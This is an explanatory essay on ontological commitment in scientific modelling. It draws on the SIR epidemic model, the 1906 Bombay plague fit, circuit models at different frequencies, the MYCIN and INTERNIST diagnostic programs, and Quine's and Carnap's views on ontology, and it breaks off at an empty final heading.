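# Ontological commitment in scientific modelling: how deciding what to include and what to ignore shapes what a model says

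## What a scientific model is

Scientists do much of their work on models instead of on the world itself. An engineer puts a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to find out how air flows around a real one, and a climate scientist solves equations for the atmosphere on a computer because nobody can run the same century twice. Such stand-ins always leave things out. The wooden car has the shape of the real one and none of its steel. Ontological commitment in scientific modelling is a topic in the philosophy of science, and it concerns what these choices commit a modeller to: what has to exist, which concepts fit the world, and what a modeller can ignore without harm. (Ontology is the study of what exists.)

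A model's target system is the part of the world that the model represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes it as a selected part or aspect of the world. Modellers start selecting before they write any equations. Someone studying measles in a town, for example, has to decide where the town ends, whether commuters count, and which facts about the residents are relevant to the disease. *The Role of Target Systems in Scientific Practice* divides this work into partitioning and abstraction, and treats the resulting target as a real part of the world.

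### The simplest epidemic model

The SIR model, named for its three groups of people (susceptible, infected, recovered), is small enough to examine in full. Kermack and McKendrick presented it in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927) as a special case of a more general theory. Epidemiologists still build on it, and *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* describes a new surge of interest in models derived from it since the COVID-19 pandemic began.

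Let S, I and R be the fractions of a population that are susceptible, infected and recovered, so that they always add up to 1. (R also includes the dead, which is why some writers read it as "removed".) These three are the model's variables, the quantities that change as the epidemic runs. The model also has two parameters, numbers that the modeller fixes beforehand. The first, β, is the rate at which an infected person makes contacts close enough to pass on the disease. The second, γ, is the rate at which infected people recover. In the notation of *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, the equations are:

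dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here dS/dt is the rate at which S changes over time. In the first equation, the susceptible group shrinks at a rate proportional to the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infected people. In the second, the infected group gains everyone the susceptible group loses, and loses a fixed share of its own members each day. In the third, the people who leave the infected group join the recovered group, where they stay.

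The model's interesting behaviour comes from the product SI, the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number infected. According to *Mathematical epidemiology*, W. H. Hamer proposed in 1906 that new infections should depend on both numbers, by a "mass action" law like the one chemists use for two reacting substances. New infections double if the number of infected people doubles, and halve if the number of susceptible people halves. This law is an assumption, which the modeller takes as given in order to write the equations.

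Suppose that β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.2 per day. An infected person then stays infectious for 1/γ, or five days, on average, and infects half a person a day while nearly everybody else is still susceptible. That makes 2.5 people in all. The number is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that a typical infected person causes early in an outbreak. In this model it equals β/γ. (Despite the letter, it has nothing to do with the recovered group R.)

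The model's best-known result is the herd immunity threshold. The second equation can be rewritten as dI/dt = γI(R0·S − 1), so infections grow while R0·S is above 1 and fall once it is below 1. Infections peak when S equals 1/R0, at which point a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population is no longer susceptible. This fraction is the threshold, which is 60% when R0 is 2.5. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19*, trace the formula to vaccination. If doctors give a perfect vaccine to a fraction v of the population, chosen evenly, each case leads to (1 − v)R0 new ones instead of R0, and this number is at most 1 when v is at least 1 − 1/R0.

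In an unchecked epidemic, the share of people who catch the disease is well above the threshold, because at the turning point many people are still infected and each of them still infects almost one other. Dividing the first equation by the third gives the final size. If nearly everyone starts out susceptible, S equals e^(−R0·R) throughout. At the end nobody is infected, so S also equals 1 − R. For an R0 of 2.5, the two expressions are equal when R is about 0.89. *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves* (2020) gives the same figure, 89% infected against a threshold of 60%.

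Kermack and McKendrick were interested in the remaining 11%. In their equations, an epidemic stops while susceptible people remain and the germ is as infectious as ever. The end of an epidemic therefore does not show that the disease ran out of people to infect or that the germ weakened, which were two common explanations. They also found that when the susceptible population starts only slightly above the threshold, it ends about as far below it.

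### What the model leaves out and what it gets wrong

Kermack and McKendrick left out births and ordinary deaths on the grounds that an epidemic is short compared with a human life. We can check whether that reason applies to a particular disease. It holds for a wave of influenza that passes in three months, but not for measles before vaccination, which came back every few years as newborn children refilled the susceptible group.

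Other omissions are unexplained. *Sensitivity to model structure* points out that the equations don't include age or geography, and Britton and colleagues add that simple models also lack households, schools and workplaces. The equations also leave out changes in behaviour. Because β is constant, people meet at the same rate in the worst week of the epidemic as in the first.

Some of the model's assumptions are false. Philosophers often call this idealisation, and they call leaving something out abstraction. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so a person is as likely to catch the disease from a stranger across town as from a spouse. When Britton and colleagues let contacts vary with age and sociability, the herd immunity threshold dropped from 60% to 43%. The model also assumes a constant recovery rate, γ, so a patient on the tenth day of illness has exactly the same chance of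 recovering by the next day as a patient on the first. Kermack and McKendrick knew this, and in their general theory they let the rates vary with the stage of the illness.

The SIR model treats people as if they could be divided without limit. *Epidemic Enhancement in Partially Immune Populations* lists among the assumptions of a closely related model that the number of individuals in each class is a continuous variable. In a town of a thousand people, the infected fraction, I, can be 0.01, which is ten patients, but it can also be 0.00001, which is a hundredth of a patient. This is usually harmless. Engineers design working pipes by treating water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules.

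Treating a population as a continuous quantity is not always harmless, though. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae* (Fowler, 2021) discusses a model of rabies in foxes that ecologists built to explain why outbreaks recur. Between outbreaks, the density of rabid foxes in the model fell as low as 10^−18 per square kilometre, which amounts to less than a billionth of one fox over all the land on Earth. In a real forest the virus would have died out, but in the equations the trace survived and grew into the next outbreak. The model's explanation of recurrence therefore depended on a fraction of an animal. Fowler concludes that continuous models of this kind are essentially incorrect when such oscillations are the point of interest. Kermack and McKendrick had already remarked in 1927 that their own equations do not strictly hold for small populations. The assumption can therefore be fine for modelling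 the peak of an epidemic but ruin a model of the quiet years between epidemics.

### Models and theories

People use the words "model" and "theory" loosely. Physicists call their best theory of elementary particles the standard model, and "it's just a model" often means only that the speaker is unsure. In *Models and Theories*, the philosopher Roman Frigg (2023) sets both uses aside, since otherwise one could not ask how models and theories are related. He also distinguishes models that represent something from models in the logician's sense, where a model is any structure that makes a given set of sentences true.

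Roughly, a theory is a body of general principles, while a model represents a particular system or kind of system. Newton's laws of motion apply to anything with mass. To calculate the Earth's path around the sun from them, a physicist has to choose a force, gravity, and describe a scene simple enough to work with, such as two perfect spheres in otherwise empty space. This scene is the model, and Newton's laws do not determine it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this point by denying that theories are "vending machines" that deliver a model when someone inserts a problem.

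Philosophers disagree about how closely models and theories are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes Ronald Giere's view that a theory is a set of models plus hypotheses that link them to the world. Each hypothesis specifies in which respects, and how closely, a model resembles its target. For example, the positions and velocities of the Earth and moon are very close to those of two particles under Newtonian gravity, while their colours are irrelevant. But some models are not based on a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, whose makers started from common sense about hunting and breeding and added some calculus. A climate model, by contrast, draws on several theories, including fluid dynamics and thermodynamics.

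The SIR model is near the Lotka–Volterra end of the spectrum. It assumes that diseases spread by contact, but the product SI does not follow from any general theory of epidemics. Looking up the theory behind the model therefore does not reveal what an epidemiologist is committed to. Most of the commitments, if there are any, come from the modeller's choices.

### What kind of thing a model is

Some scientific models, such as Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA, are physical objects. The SIR model of epidemics is not, and philosophers disagree about what sort of thing it is. Some take such models to be mathematical structures, others take them to be equations or descriptions, and others compare them with fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes. Tarja Knuuttila regards models as artifacts that people build in order to learn things. Frigg reviews the candidates and finds no single definition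 that covers everything scientists use as a model. Ontological commitment in modelling is mostly about a separate question, which is what a scientist claims about the world by relying on a model. Two epidemiologists could disagree about whether the SIR model is a fiction or a structure and still agree that births make no difference to a three-month wave of influenza.

### Plague in Bombay

Equations describe an actual place only once somebody links them to it. Kermack and McKendrick linked theirs to the island of Bombay by plotting a bell-shaped curve, derived from their constant-rate equations, over the weekly plague deaths there between December 1905 and July 1906. The deaths rose to a peak and then fell, and the curve roughly followed them.

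Kermack and McKendrick assumed that plague in humans reflected plague in rats. They also made five assumptions about the rats: all were equally susceptible; all had an equal chance of infection; the rates of infectivity, recovery and death stayed constant throughout each rat's illness; every infected rat died or became immune; and fleas were so plentiful that the disease spread as if by direct contact. "None of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled," they wrote, and they warned against inferring the constants' actual values from the fit.

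Kermack and McKendrick's model leaves out the time of year by treating the infection and removal rates as constants. They noted that their curve for the plague epidemic in Bombay implied rates that did not vary during the epidemic. According to Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, the chart with this curve is the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology. Bacaër went back to the reports of the period, which show that plague returned to Bombay in a marked seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. Assuming constant rates also led to quite unrealistic values for the model's parameters. Bacaër concludes that the seasons drove the epidemic of 1906, and that it is not an example of an epidemic stopping because the number of susceptible people fell below a threshold.

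Kermack and McKendrick modelled plague with rates that stay the same throughout the year. They never wrote that the seasons have no effect on the disease, but anyone who accepted the model's curve as the explanation of why the deaths stopped had accepted that claim. The model also omits the patients' names, and nobody would take this as a claim that they had none. Births are harder to classify. The equations have no term for them, which one could read as leaving births outside the model's scope or as a false claim that no children were born. These cases raise the question of when leaving something out amounts to a claim about the world.

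## Why choosing a representation means deciding what to ignore

If Kermack and McKendrick had added the seasons to their plague model, it would still have lacked the layout of the streets, the price of grain and almost everything else about Bombay. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, argued that no representation escapes this, and that anyone who picks one has thereby decided what to see in the world and what to ignore. All three worked on artificial intelligence at MIT. They were writing about the forms in which computer programs store knowledge, such as lists of rules or formulas in logic, but their argument does not depend on computers and applies equally to maps and equations. It runs as follows:

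1. Reasoning goes on inside the reasoner, but most of the things people reason about are outside, so a reasoner has to work on a stand-in.
2. The only perfectly accurate stand-in for a thing is the thing itself.
3. Every representation is therefore imperfect, and attends to some things while ignoring others.
4. Selecting a representation therefore already means making a set of decisions about how and what to see in the world.

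Davis and colleagues call these decisions ontological commitments.

Davis and colleagues use a plan for assembling a bicycle as their example of a stand-in. Someone can work out the order of the steps without touching a wheel or a chain. They add that action can also replace reasoning, since a mechanic can try a part to see whether it fits.

Choosing a representation means deciding what to ignore, because no representation of a natural thing includes everything about it. This follows from Davis and colleagues' remark that the complexity of the natural world is effectively limitless. They exempt mathematical objects, which a program can store exactly. They also claim that only the thing itself is perfectly accurate, because anything else differs from it, if only in location. The argument doesn't need this stronger claim, and a difference isn't always an inaccuracy. Nobody who reads a street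 map of Bombay in London concludes that Bombay is in London. The map is inaccurate only if it shows a street where there is none.

Whether ignoring something means deciding to ignore it depends on what counts as a decision. An epidemiologist who has never heard that fleas carry plague does not decide to leave fleas out of a model. Davis and colleagues describe the decisions as unavoidable, so they can't mean that modellers always deliberate. They compare a representation to a strong pair of glasses, which bring one part of the world into focus and blur the rest whether or not the wearer thinks about it. They also consider the blurring useful, because nobody could reason about everything at once.

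In a footnote, Davis and colleagues call their term "ontological commitment" perhaps not precisely correct, since ontology strictly concerns what exists and they were describing ways of viewing the world. (Philosophers who follow W. V. Quine use the term for what has to exist if a theory is true.) Davis and colleagues suggest either talking only about how to view the world, with no claims about what exists, or taking the "world" to mean the one inside an expert's mind, where rules and typical cases plausibly do exist.

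Reading the term as being about an expert's mind suits some computer programs. The medical program INTERNIST, for example, started as an attempt to copy how one physician, Jack Myers, made diagnoses, and *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* records its nickname, "Jack in the box". That reading does not suit the SIR model, whose users want to know about measles rather than Kermack's idea of measles. For scientific models, then, the wider sense of the term concerns how to view the world.

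### One circuit at two frequencies

Davis and colleagues illustrate the argument with electronic circuits. Engineers usually use the lumped-element model, which treats a circuit as separate components joined by connections that carry signals instantly. In reality, signals travel no faster than light, so a voltage change at one end of a wire takes time to reach the other.

Whether the delay matters depends on the wavelength, the distance a signal travels in one cycle. The wavelength equals the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, divided by the frequency. Mains electricity in Europe runs at 50 Hz (cycles per second), so its wavelength is 6,000 km. A Wi-Fi signal at 5 GHz, or 5 billion cycles per second, has a wavelength of 6 cm.

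Light travels the length of a 3 cm wire in a tenth of a nanosecond (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second). At 50 Hz, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so the voltage at the far end of the wire lags behind the voltage at the near end by five billionths of a cycle, which is too little for an ordinary instrument to detect. At 5 GHz, a cycle lasts a fifth of a nanosecond, so the far end lags by half a cycle, and the voltage is highest at one end when it is lowest at the other. The wire then has no single voltage. An engineer has to think of it as something with length, along which a wave moves, so the change of frequency requires different concepts as well as different numbers.

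IEEE's *Distributed parameter circuits* gives a rule of thumb that the lumped model stops working once a conductor is about a tenth of a wavelength long. That is 6 mm at 5 GHz and 600 km at 50 Hz, so a power line that crosses a continent needs a distributed model even at mains frequency. The simplest model of a wire also ignores the magnetic field around it, which can cause trouble at lower frequencies. Berggren (2023), in *Lumped-Element Abstraction*, warns that a carelessly designed wire of a few centimetres can pick up stray voltages of the order of volts at frequencies well below FM radio. Berggren adds that many recent graduates learn this when an expensive prototype fails.

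Engineers can make a model's assumptions true by building systems that satisfy them. Slides for an MIT circuits course on edX list the conditions under which the lumped model holds, such as that no magnetic field changes outside the components, followed by the line "We're engineers! So, let's make it true!" Engineers then build circuits that meet these conditions, which the slides call self-imposed constraints. Most scientists can't change what they study in this way. An epidemiologist, for example, can't rebuild a town so that everyone mixes evenly.

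### Three layers of commitment in two medical programs

Davis and colleagues say that a modeller makes these choices in layers. Their examples are two diagnostic programs from the 1970s. A group at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics, and a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST for all of internal medicine.

A modeller first chooses a notation. MYCIN's builders wrote medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives examples from the 200 rules the program then had. One applies to a bacterium that the laboratory has not yet identified for certain. If the bacterium stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The rule gives this conclusion a strength of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

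INTERNIST's builders instead wrote a profile of each disease, and the program compared patients with the profiles. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains the two numbers attached to each finding in a profile. The first, from 0 to 5, rates how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the second, from 1 to 5, shows how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a 0 and a 4, because a fever by itself gives no reason to suspect the disease even though most patients with it have one. A doctor who learned medicine from INTERNIST would think of it as a collection of typical cases, rather than the web of links between symptoms and causes they would have learned from MYCIN.

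How much anyone commits to by choosing a notation is debatable. MYCIN's builders first considered a network of linked facts. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they found it hard to fit the untidy knowledge of infectious disease into such a network, and the physicians on the team found rules easier to understand and criticise. The team could use rules for these reasons without believing that medicine consists of them. Davis and colleagues make the milder claim that a notation suggests people can ignore whatever is hard to express in it.

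INTERNIST's builders also had to choose how to group diseases. They could have grouped them by cause, with infections in one place and cancers in another, but they grouped them mainly by organ. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) explains that each disease could have only one place in the scheme. Glandular fever affects both the liver and the lymph nodes, but the builders filed it under the lymph nodes, so a search of the liver diseases would have missed it. They avoided this problem by having the program assemble a new list of rival diagnoses for every patient. Two diseases counted as rivals if together they explained no more of the patient's symptoms than one of them did alone.

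The last choice is which particular entries to include. Davis and colleagues ask whether a list of diseases should include alcoholism, chronic fatigue syndrome or homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association removed from its list of disorders in 1973. Doctors argued about such cases long before anyone wanted to put the answers into a computer program. Other omissions were practical, as when MYCIN at first covered only bacteria. Its builders added viruses and fungi when they turned to meningitis, which both can cause.

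### Whether error is inevitable

Davis and colleagues also concluded that anything that reasons about the natural world "long enough and broadly enough" is "guaranteed to err". In their view, careful logic can't prevent this, because the reasoner's representation of the world must be wrong somewhere, and some conclusions drawn from it will be wrong too.

Leaving things out of a description does not by itself lead to false conclusions. Suppose a doctor's notes on a patient contain just three entries: she is over 55, she has jaundice, and she has no fever. The notes leave out nearly everything about her, but all three entries are true, so anything the doctor validly deduces from them will also be true. Davis and colleagues confuse incompleteness with falsehood when they write that in describing the world we must "lie, by omission at least".

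Davis and colleagues need another premise to reach their conclusion. It could be that a representation may contain falsehoods, such as the SIR model's assumption that everyone mixes evenly. But they say only that descriptions can add falsehoods, and the doctor's notes add none. The premise could also be that a reasoner may go beyond deduction, for example by expecting the next patient to resemble the last twenty. Or it could be that a reasoner may assume that nothing outside the representation affects the result (a closure assumption).

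Closure assumptions are common in medicine. Pople describes a doctor who believes that an illness is X, Y or Z, rules out X and Y, and concludes that it is Z. The logic is valid, but as Pople notes, the conclusion holds only if the premises are correct, and the patient may have a fourth disease the doctor never considered. INTERNIST used the same method and treated each list of rival diagnoses as complete.

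A very cautious doctor could avoid the risk by concluding only that the patient has Z or something else. This is bound to be true, but a surgeon couldn't use it to decide whether to operate. Similarly, forecasters can't deduce next week's measles cases from this week's without assuming that no infected traveller will arrive. So Davis and colleagues are close to right about people who want answers they can use. If each of 500 conclusions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At least one error is then very likely, though not guaranteed, and it would be less likely for someone whose error rate fell with experience.

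Davis and colleagues used the claim to answer the many researchers in artificial intelligence who held that programs should draw only logically sound conclusions. Davis and colleagues argued that if sound reasoning leads to errors anyway, it makes sense to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of methods that jump to likely conclusions. The weaker claim supports this argument nearly as well, since a doctor who reasons by elimination has already taken a risk by trusting the list. Sound deduction still has one advantage, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge. If a conclusion is false, the fault must be in the premises, so people know where to look.

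### Whether the thesis is trivial

Every representation leaves something out, so that fact alone gives nobody a reason to prefer one representation to another, as a sceptic could point out to Davis and colleagues. Their thesis becomes interesting when we look at what follows from particular choices, and the history of the medical programs is a good example.

Some omissions do much more harm than others. INTERNIST's disease profiles could not describe where organs are in relation to each other. In one test case, something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program had no way to determine whether the swelling came from the liver or the pancreas. Its diagnosis was liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis. Including more detail, however, can require too much computation. Pople's group had earlier built programs around a detailed network of causes and effects, and gave this up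 partly because the searches took too much computing. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, report the same problem with later programs that used causal reasoning, which were impractically slow if they examined every case in depth. The remedy they describe is to start with simple associations and bring in the detailed causes only when those fail.

Early choices also limit later ones. INTERNIST had no representation of time, so its users entered all of a patient's symptoms as one list, regardless of the order in which they appeared. Adding dates would not have been enough, because each disease profile mixed findings from all stages of an illness. Pople explains that this prevented the program from checking whether a patient's symptoms had come in the right order. Fixing it would have required taking apart more than 500 profiles, which by 1982 represented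 15 person-years of work.

Finally, people who work within a representation may not notice what it lacks. Pople, drawing on studies of how doctors think, writes that a doctor with the wrong idea of a case may dismiss important findings, and is even more likely to never ask the questions that would have corrected it. Programs had the same weakness, but were more strictly limited. MYCIN described patients, their infections and their drugs with 65 attributes. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything of clinical relevance, but the program had no attribute for recording what they left out.

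A test can ignore the same things as the model it tests. When Miller and colleagues evaluated INTERNIST, they started with 42 published hospital cases but dropped 23 because at least one of the patient's major diseases was not in the program. They reasoned that such cases would not be a fair test, since INTERNIST could not name a disease it did not contain. In the remaining cases, they compared its answers with diagnoses that pathologists had mostly confirmed. It got 25 of 43 major diagnoses right, against 28 for the hospital's own doctors and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Dropping the other cases was fair to the program's method of reasoning, but the score does not show how often a doctor who relied on INTERNIST would have met a patient whose disease was missing from it.

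## What "ontological commitment" means

INTERNIST's builders knew that symptoms appear in an order, but their program could not record it. Whether this omission committed them to anything depends on what "commitment" means. Philosophers use "ontological commitment" in a strict sense, which Davis and colleagues knew they were stretching, and computer scientists use it in at least two other senses.

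The strict sense comes from W. V. Quine, who wanted to establish what a theory requires to exist before arguing about whether it does exist. In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) proposed that a theory is committed to an entity if and only if the theory's bound variables must be able to refer to that entity for its statements to be true. A bound variable is the x in "there is an x such that" or "for every x". In ordinary English, "something" and "everything" play the same role.

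One of Quine's examples is "Some dogs are white". In logical form this becomes:

There is an x such that x is a dog and x is white.

∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x))

For this to be true, at least one of the things that x can stand for has to be a white dog. Whiteness and doghood don't have to exist, because x never stands for either. But the translation of "Some species can interbreed" begins "there is an x and there is a y such that x is a species and y is a species", so its variables have to stand for species, which are abstract things and not animals.

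Quine relied on variables because people also name things that don't exist. Nineteenth-century astronomers gave the name Vulcan to a planet they thought circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Someone who denies that Vulcan exists uses the name but is not committed to the planet. Quine, following Bertrand Russell, would replace the name with a description, so that the denial becomes roughly "there is no x such that x is a planet inside Mercury's orbit".

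General statements need not carry a commitment either. *Ontological Commitment* (Durante, 2018) contrasts "there are ghosts" with "ghosts are diaphanous". The first is false unless there is a ghost. The second means "for every y, if y is a ghost, then y is diaphanous", which is true if there are no ghosts, since nothing breaks the rule. Many results about models have this second form. "In any population that mixes evenly and has constant rates, infections peak when S equals 1/R0" is true even if no such population has ever existed. An epidemiologist takes on a commitment only by adding that Bombay, say, was such a population.

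### Theories and the people who use them

Quine applied the criterion to theories first, and to people only through the theories they accept. This matters for models because scientists often use a model without accepting it. As a description of Bombay, Kermack and McKendrick's model is committed to a population of equally susceptible rats, but they themselves were not, since they wrote that none of their assumptions strictly held. People can also accept a theory without noticing everything it requires.

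Quine warned that the criterion shows only what a theory requires to exist, not what exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment*, Quine would decide what to believe in by putting the rival theories into logical form, choosing the best one (partly for its simplicity and fruitfulness), and then believing in whatever that theory needs. The last step is the basis of the indispensability argument, that we should believe in numbers because our best science can't do without them. Someone can use the criterion to find out what a model requires without taking that step.

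### Centaurs, unicorns and false models

Quine's criterion concerns what a theory's variables *have to* be able to refer to, but "have to" is hard to explain. Quine distrusted talk of necessity, and the simplest reading avoids it. On this reading, we consider every collection of actually existing things that would make the theory true if its variables ranged over just those things. The theory is committed to elephants if each of these collections contains an elephant. This gives the right result for the theory "there are elephants".

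The criterion fails for "there are centaurs". No collection of actual things makes that sentence true, so it is vacuously true that every collection which makes it true contains a centaur. The same holds for unicorns, teapots and anything else, so the criterion commits the sentence to everything. It does the same for "there are unicorns". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment* credit this objection to Richard Cartwright in 1954 and to Israel Scheffler and Noam Chomsky in 1958. Restricting the criterion to true theories would not help much, because people would then have to know which theories were true before they could ask about commitments, and Quine wanted them to consider commitments when choosing between theories.

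This puzzle affects scientific models as well as claims about mythical animals, because models are usually false as stated. The SIR model, read as a description of a real town, requires people who mix perfectly evenly, and a textbook pendulum requires a string with no mass. Neither exists, so on the simple reading both models are committed to exactly the same things. A critic who objected to the even mixing in the SIR model would have to find it in the pendulum model too.

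The usual repair is to define a theory's commitments as what must exist if the theory is true. Philosophers call the ways things could have been "possible worlds", so a theory is committed to centaurs if there are centaurs in every possible world where the theory is true. Since some possible worlds have centaurs and no unicorns, the two sentences now have different commitments, as do the town and the pendulum.

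The repair creates a new problem. Many philosophers think that if numbers exist at all, they exist in every possible world. In that case every theory is committed to them, including the theory that there are no numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these shared commitments cancel out when we compare two theories that differ only over things that might or might not have existed. Rats and viruses are such things, so epidemiologists can mostly ignore the problem.

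The other problem is harder for them to ignore. A theory that contradicts itself is true in no possible world, so it is again committed to everything. Modellers can contradict themselves with ordinary assumptions. The SIR model allows a town to have a hundredth of a patient. If we add that patients come only in whole numbers, no possible town fits the description, so the model is committed to everything, including centaurs.

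Logicians can avoid this with a stricter notion of entailment, which requires a conclusion to be relevant to the premises. A theory is then committed to whatever it entails in this stricter sense. This gives sensible answers about towns and pendulums, but it gives up the test Quine wanted, which people with opposed views could apply and get the same result. Everyone agrees that "someone is a parent" entails that there are children. But philosophers were already arguing about whether "someone is human" entails that humanity exists over and above the humans.

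### Avoiding a commitment by rewording

People can sometimes avoid a commitment by rewording a claim. "The typical infected person infects 2.5 others" appears to be about somebody who infects two and a half people. An epidemiologist can instead say that the number of new infections divided by the number of people who could have caused them is 2.5. Quine accepted such paraphrases, and held that we are committed to the existence of species only until someone finds a way to reword our claims about them.

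A good paraphrase can be hard to find. In a 1970 dialogue, David and Stephanie Lewis imagined a philosopher who believes only in material things and has to account for the holes in a piece of cheese. The philosopher can paraphrase "there are holes in this cheese" as "this cheese is perforated". But "there are as many holes in the cheese as crackers on the plate" requires something to count, so the philosopher does better to count the linings of the holes, which are made of cheese.

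William Alston objected in 1958 that a paraphrase with the same truth conditions as the original requires the same things to exist, so it avoids no commitments. If its truth conditions are different, it can't show that the original lacked those commitments. The best reply is that a paraphrase is a replacement. The speaker gives up the old sentence and takes on the new one's commitments instead, provided that the new sentence does everything the speaker needed the old one for.

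This condition is a useful check on models. An epidemiologist loses nothing by giving up the typical infected person. In the rabies model that Fowler discussed, though, the makers could not reword away the minute fraction of a fox. If they had reworded it as a tiny chance that one rabid fox was still alive, the virus would almost certainly have died out, and the model would no longer have explained why outbreaks recur.

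### Ontology and ideology

Quine, in *Ontology and Ideology* (1951), separated two questions about a theory. Its ontology is the range of things its variables have to stand for. Its ideology is the range of ideas that people can express in it. (Quine meant nothing political by the word and regretted its connotations.)

Two theories can have the same ontology and different ideologies. Quine's example is a pair of theories about the real numbers, which are all the numbers on a continuous line, including fractions and the square root of 2. In both theories, the variables range over the real numbers and nothing else. Only one of them lets us express "x is a whole number", although x can stand for a whole number in both.

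Leaving out the concept "whole number" can make a theory complete, which means that its axioms settle every question people can ask in its language. Alfred Tarski proved that one theory without this concept is complete. Kurt Gödel had already proved that no usable and consistent set of axioms can settle every question about the whole numbers. If people could express "whole number" in Tarski's theory, they could ask all the questions of ordinary arithmetic in it, so it could not be complete.

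Many modelling decisions concern ideology in this sense. An engineer who moves from 50 Hz to 5 GHz is still studying the same wire, but needs the concept of a voltage at a point along it. When Britton and colleagues let contacts vary with age and sociability in their epidemic model, the herd immunity threshold fell, although they had only drawn distinctions among the people already there. When the American Psychiatric Association took homosexuality off its list of disorders, the argument was about whether the concept of a disorder applied to gay people, not whether gay people existed.

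Quine thought talk of "ideas" was murky, and suggested that we could often ask instead whether a sentence in one language has a translation in another. This works well for computer programs. "The fever came before the rash" has no translation into INTERNIST's lists of findings, so we can see what the program lacked without guessing what its builders had in mind.

Some modelling decisions are about what exists. A model of plague, for example, requires fleas to exist only if it includes them. Sometimes the modeller can choose whether a decision is about what exists or about which concept to apply. "This patient is elderly" applies a concept to a patient, while "there is an age group to which this patient belongs" has a variable that stands for age groups. By Quine's criterion, only the second is committed to the existence of age groups, but it is hard to see what an epidemiologist would gain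 or lose by switching. Davis and colleagues were right to suspect that "ontological" was the wrong word for most of what they described.

### Two definitions from computer science

In the early 1990s, computer scientists who wanted programs to share knowledge adopted the vocabulary of ontology and changed its meaning. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) describes an ontology as a set of defined terms with rules for using them. A program commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions. The program needn't contain any particular theory, so long as its answers fit the shared vocabulary.

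Gruber also recommended making as few claims about the world as the job allows, so that everyone who shares a vocabulary can add to it in their own way. For example, he first defined a physical quantity, such as the length of a railway track, as a number stored to a certain precision together with one of seven standard units. But the precision is a fact about computers, not railway tracks, and the choice of units would exclude engineers who measure in feet. He revised the definition to allow any real number and any unit of measure.

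Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta, in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments* (1994), found Gruber's notion too dependent on the choice of words, because an English and an Italian vocabulary can share the same ontology, and Quine's too weak, because it misses assumptions that people make when they choose their terms. Their example is the sentence "there is an x such that x is an apple and x is red". Logic treats "apple" and "red" in the same way, so x could be read as a patch of redness that happens to be an apple. People who use the sentence mean a thing that could have been green and still been the same thing, but could not have been something other than an apple. For them, an ontological commitment is a set of constraints that excludes unintended interpretations.

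Epidemiologists need such constraints too. In the SIR model, "person" works like "apple" and "infected" like "red", since someone who moves from one group to the next is still the same person. "Case" is less clear. If one health department counts infected people and another counts infections, someone who catches the disease twice is one case for the first department and two for the second. The departments could then report different totals even if they agreed about every patient.

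### Whether choosing a framework is a practical matter

Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophers who argued about whether numbers exist had put the question badly. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he wrote that anyone who wants to talk about a new kind of thing must first introduce a framework, a set of new expressions with rules for using them. Inside the framework of numbers, we can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer by calculation. Inside the framework of everyday things, we can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, and answer by looking. The question "Are there numbers?" is trivial inside the framework, because five is a number. If someone asks it about the framework as a whole, Carnap thought the only real question was the practical one of whether to use the framework. He thought people should decide that by considering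 how efficient, fruitful and simple the framework is, and that they could adopt it without believing that its objects are real.

Many modellers would accept this. An epidemiologist can treat the division of people into susceptible, infected and recovered as a convenient way of talking, and reserve the word "fact" for how many people are infected on a given day.

In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, Quine (1951) replied that Carnap's distinction depends on notation. "Are there numbers?" looks special only in a language with separate variables for numbers. If the same x can stand for numbers and for other things, it is the same kind of question as "Are there primes above a hundred?" Quine's deeper objection was that Carnap needed a sharp line between truths that depend on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the facts, and Quine did not believe there was one. He would agree that choosing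 a framework is a matter of convenience, but only if Carnap admitted the same of every scientific hypothesis. Philosophers still disagree about who was right. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched.

For models, Quine's position seems methodologically stronger, because a framework can fail for factual reasons. An engineer who assigns a single voltage to a 3 cm wire at 5 GHz will get wrong answers because of how waves travel along wires. Carnap allowed for this, writing that knowledge of the facts usually influences the choice of a language. But if evidence about the wire can count against the framework, the engineer must still examine the wire, even if the choice of framework is called practical.

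### Three commitments in the SIR model

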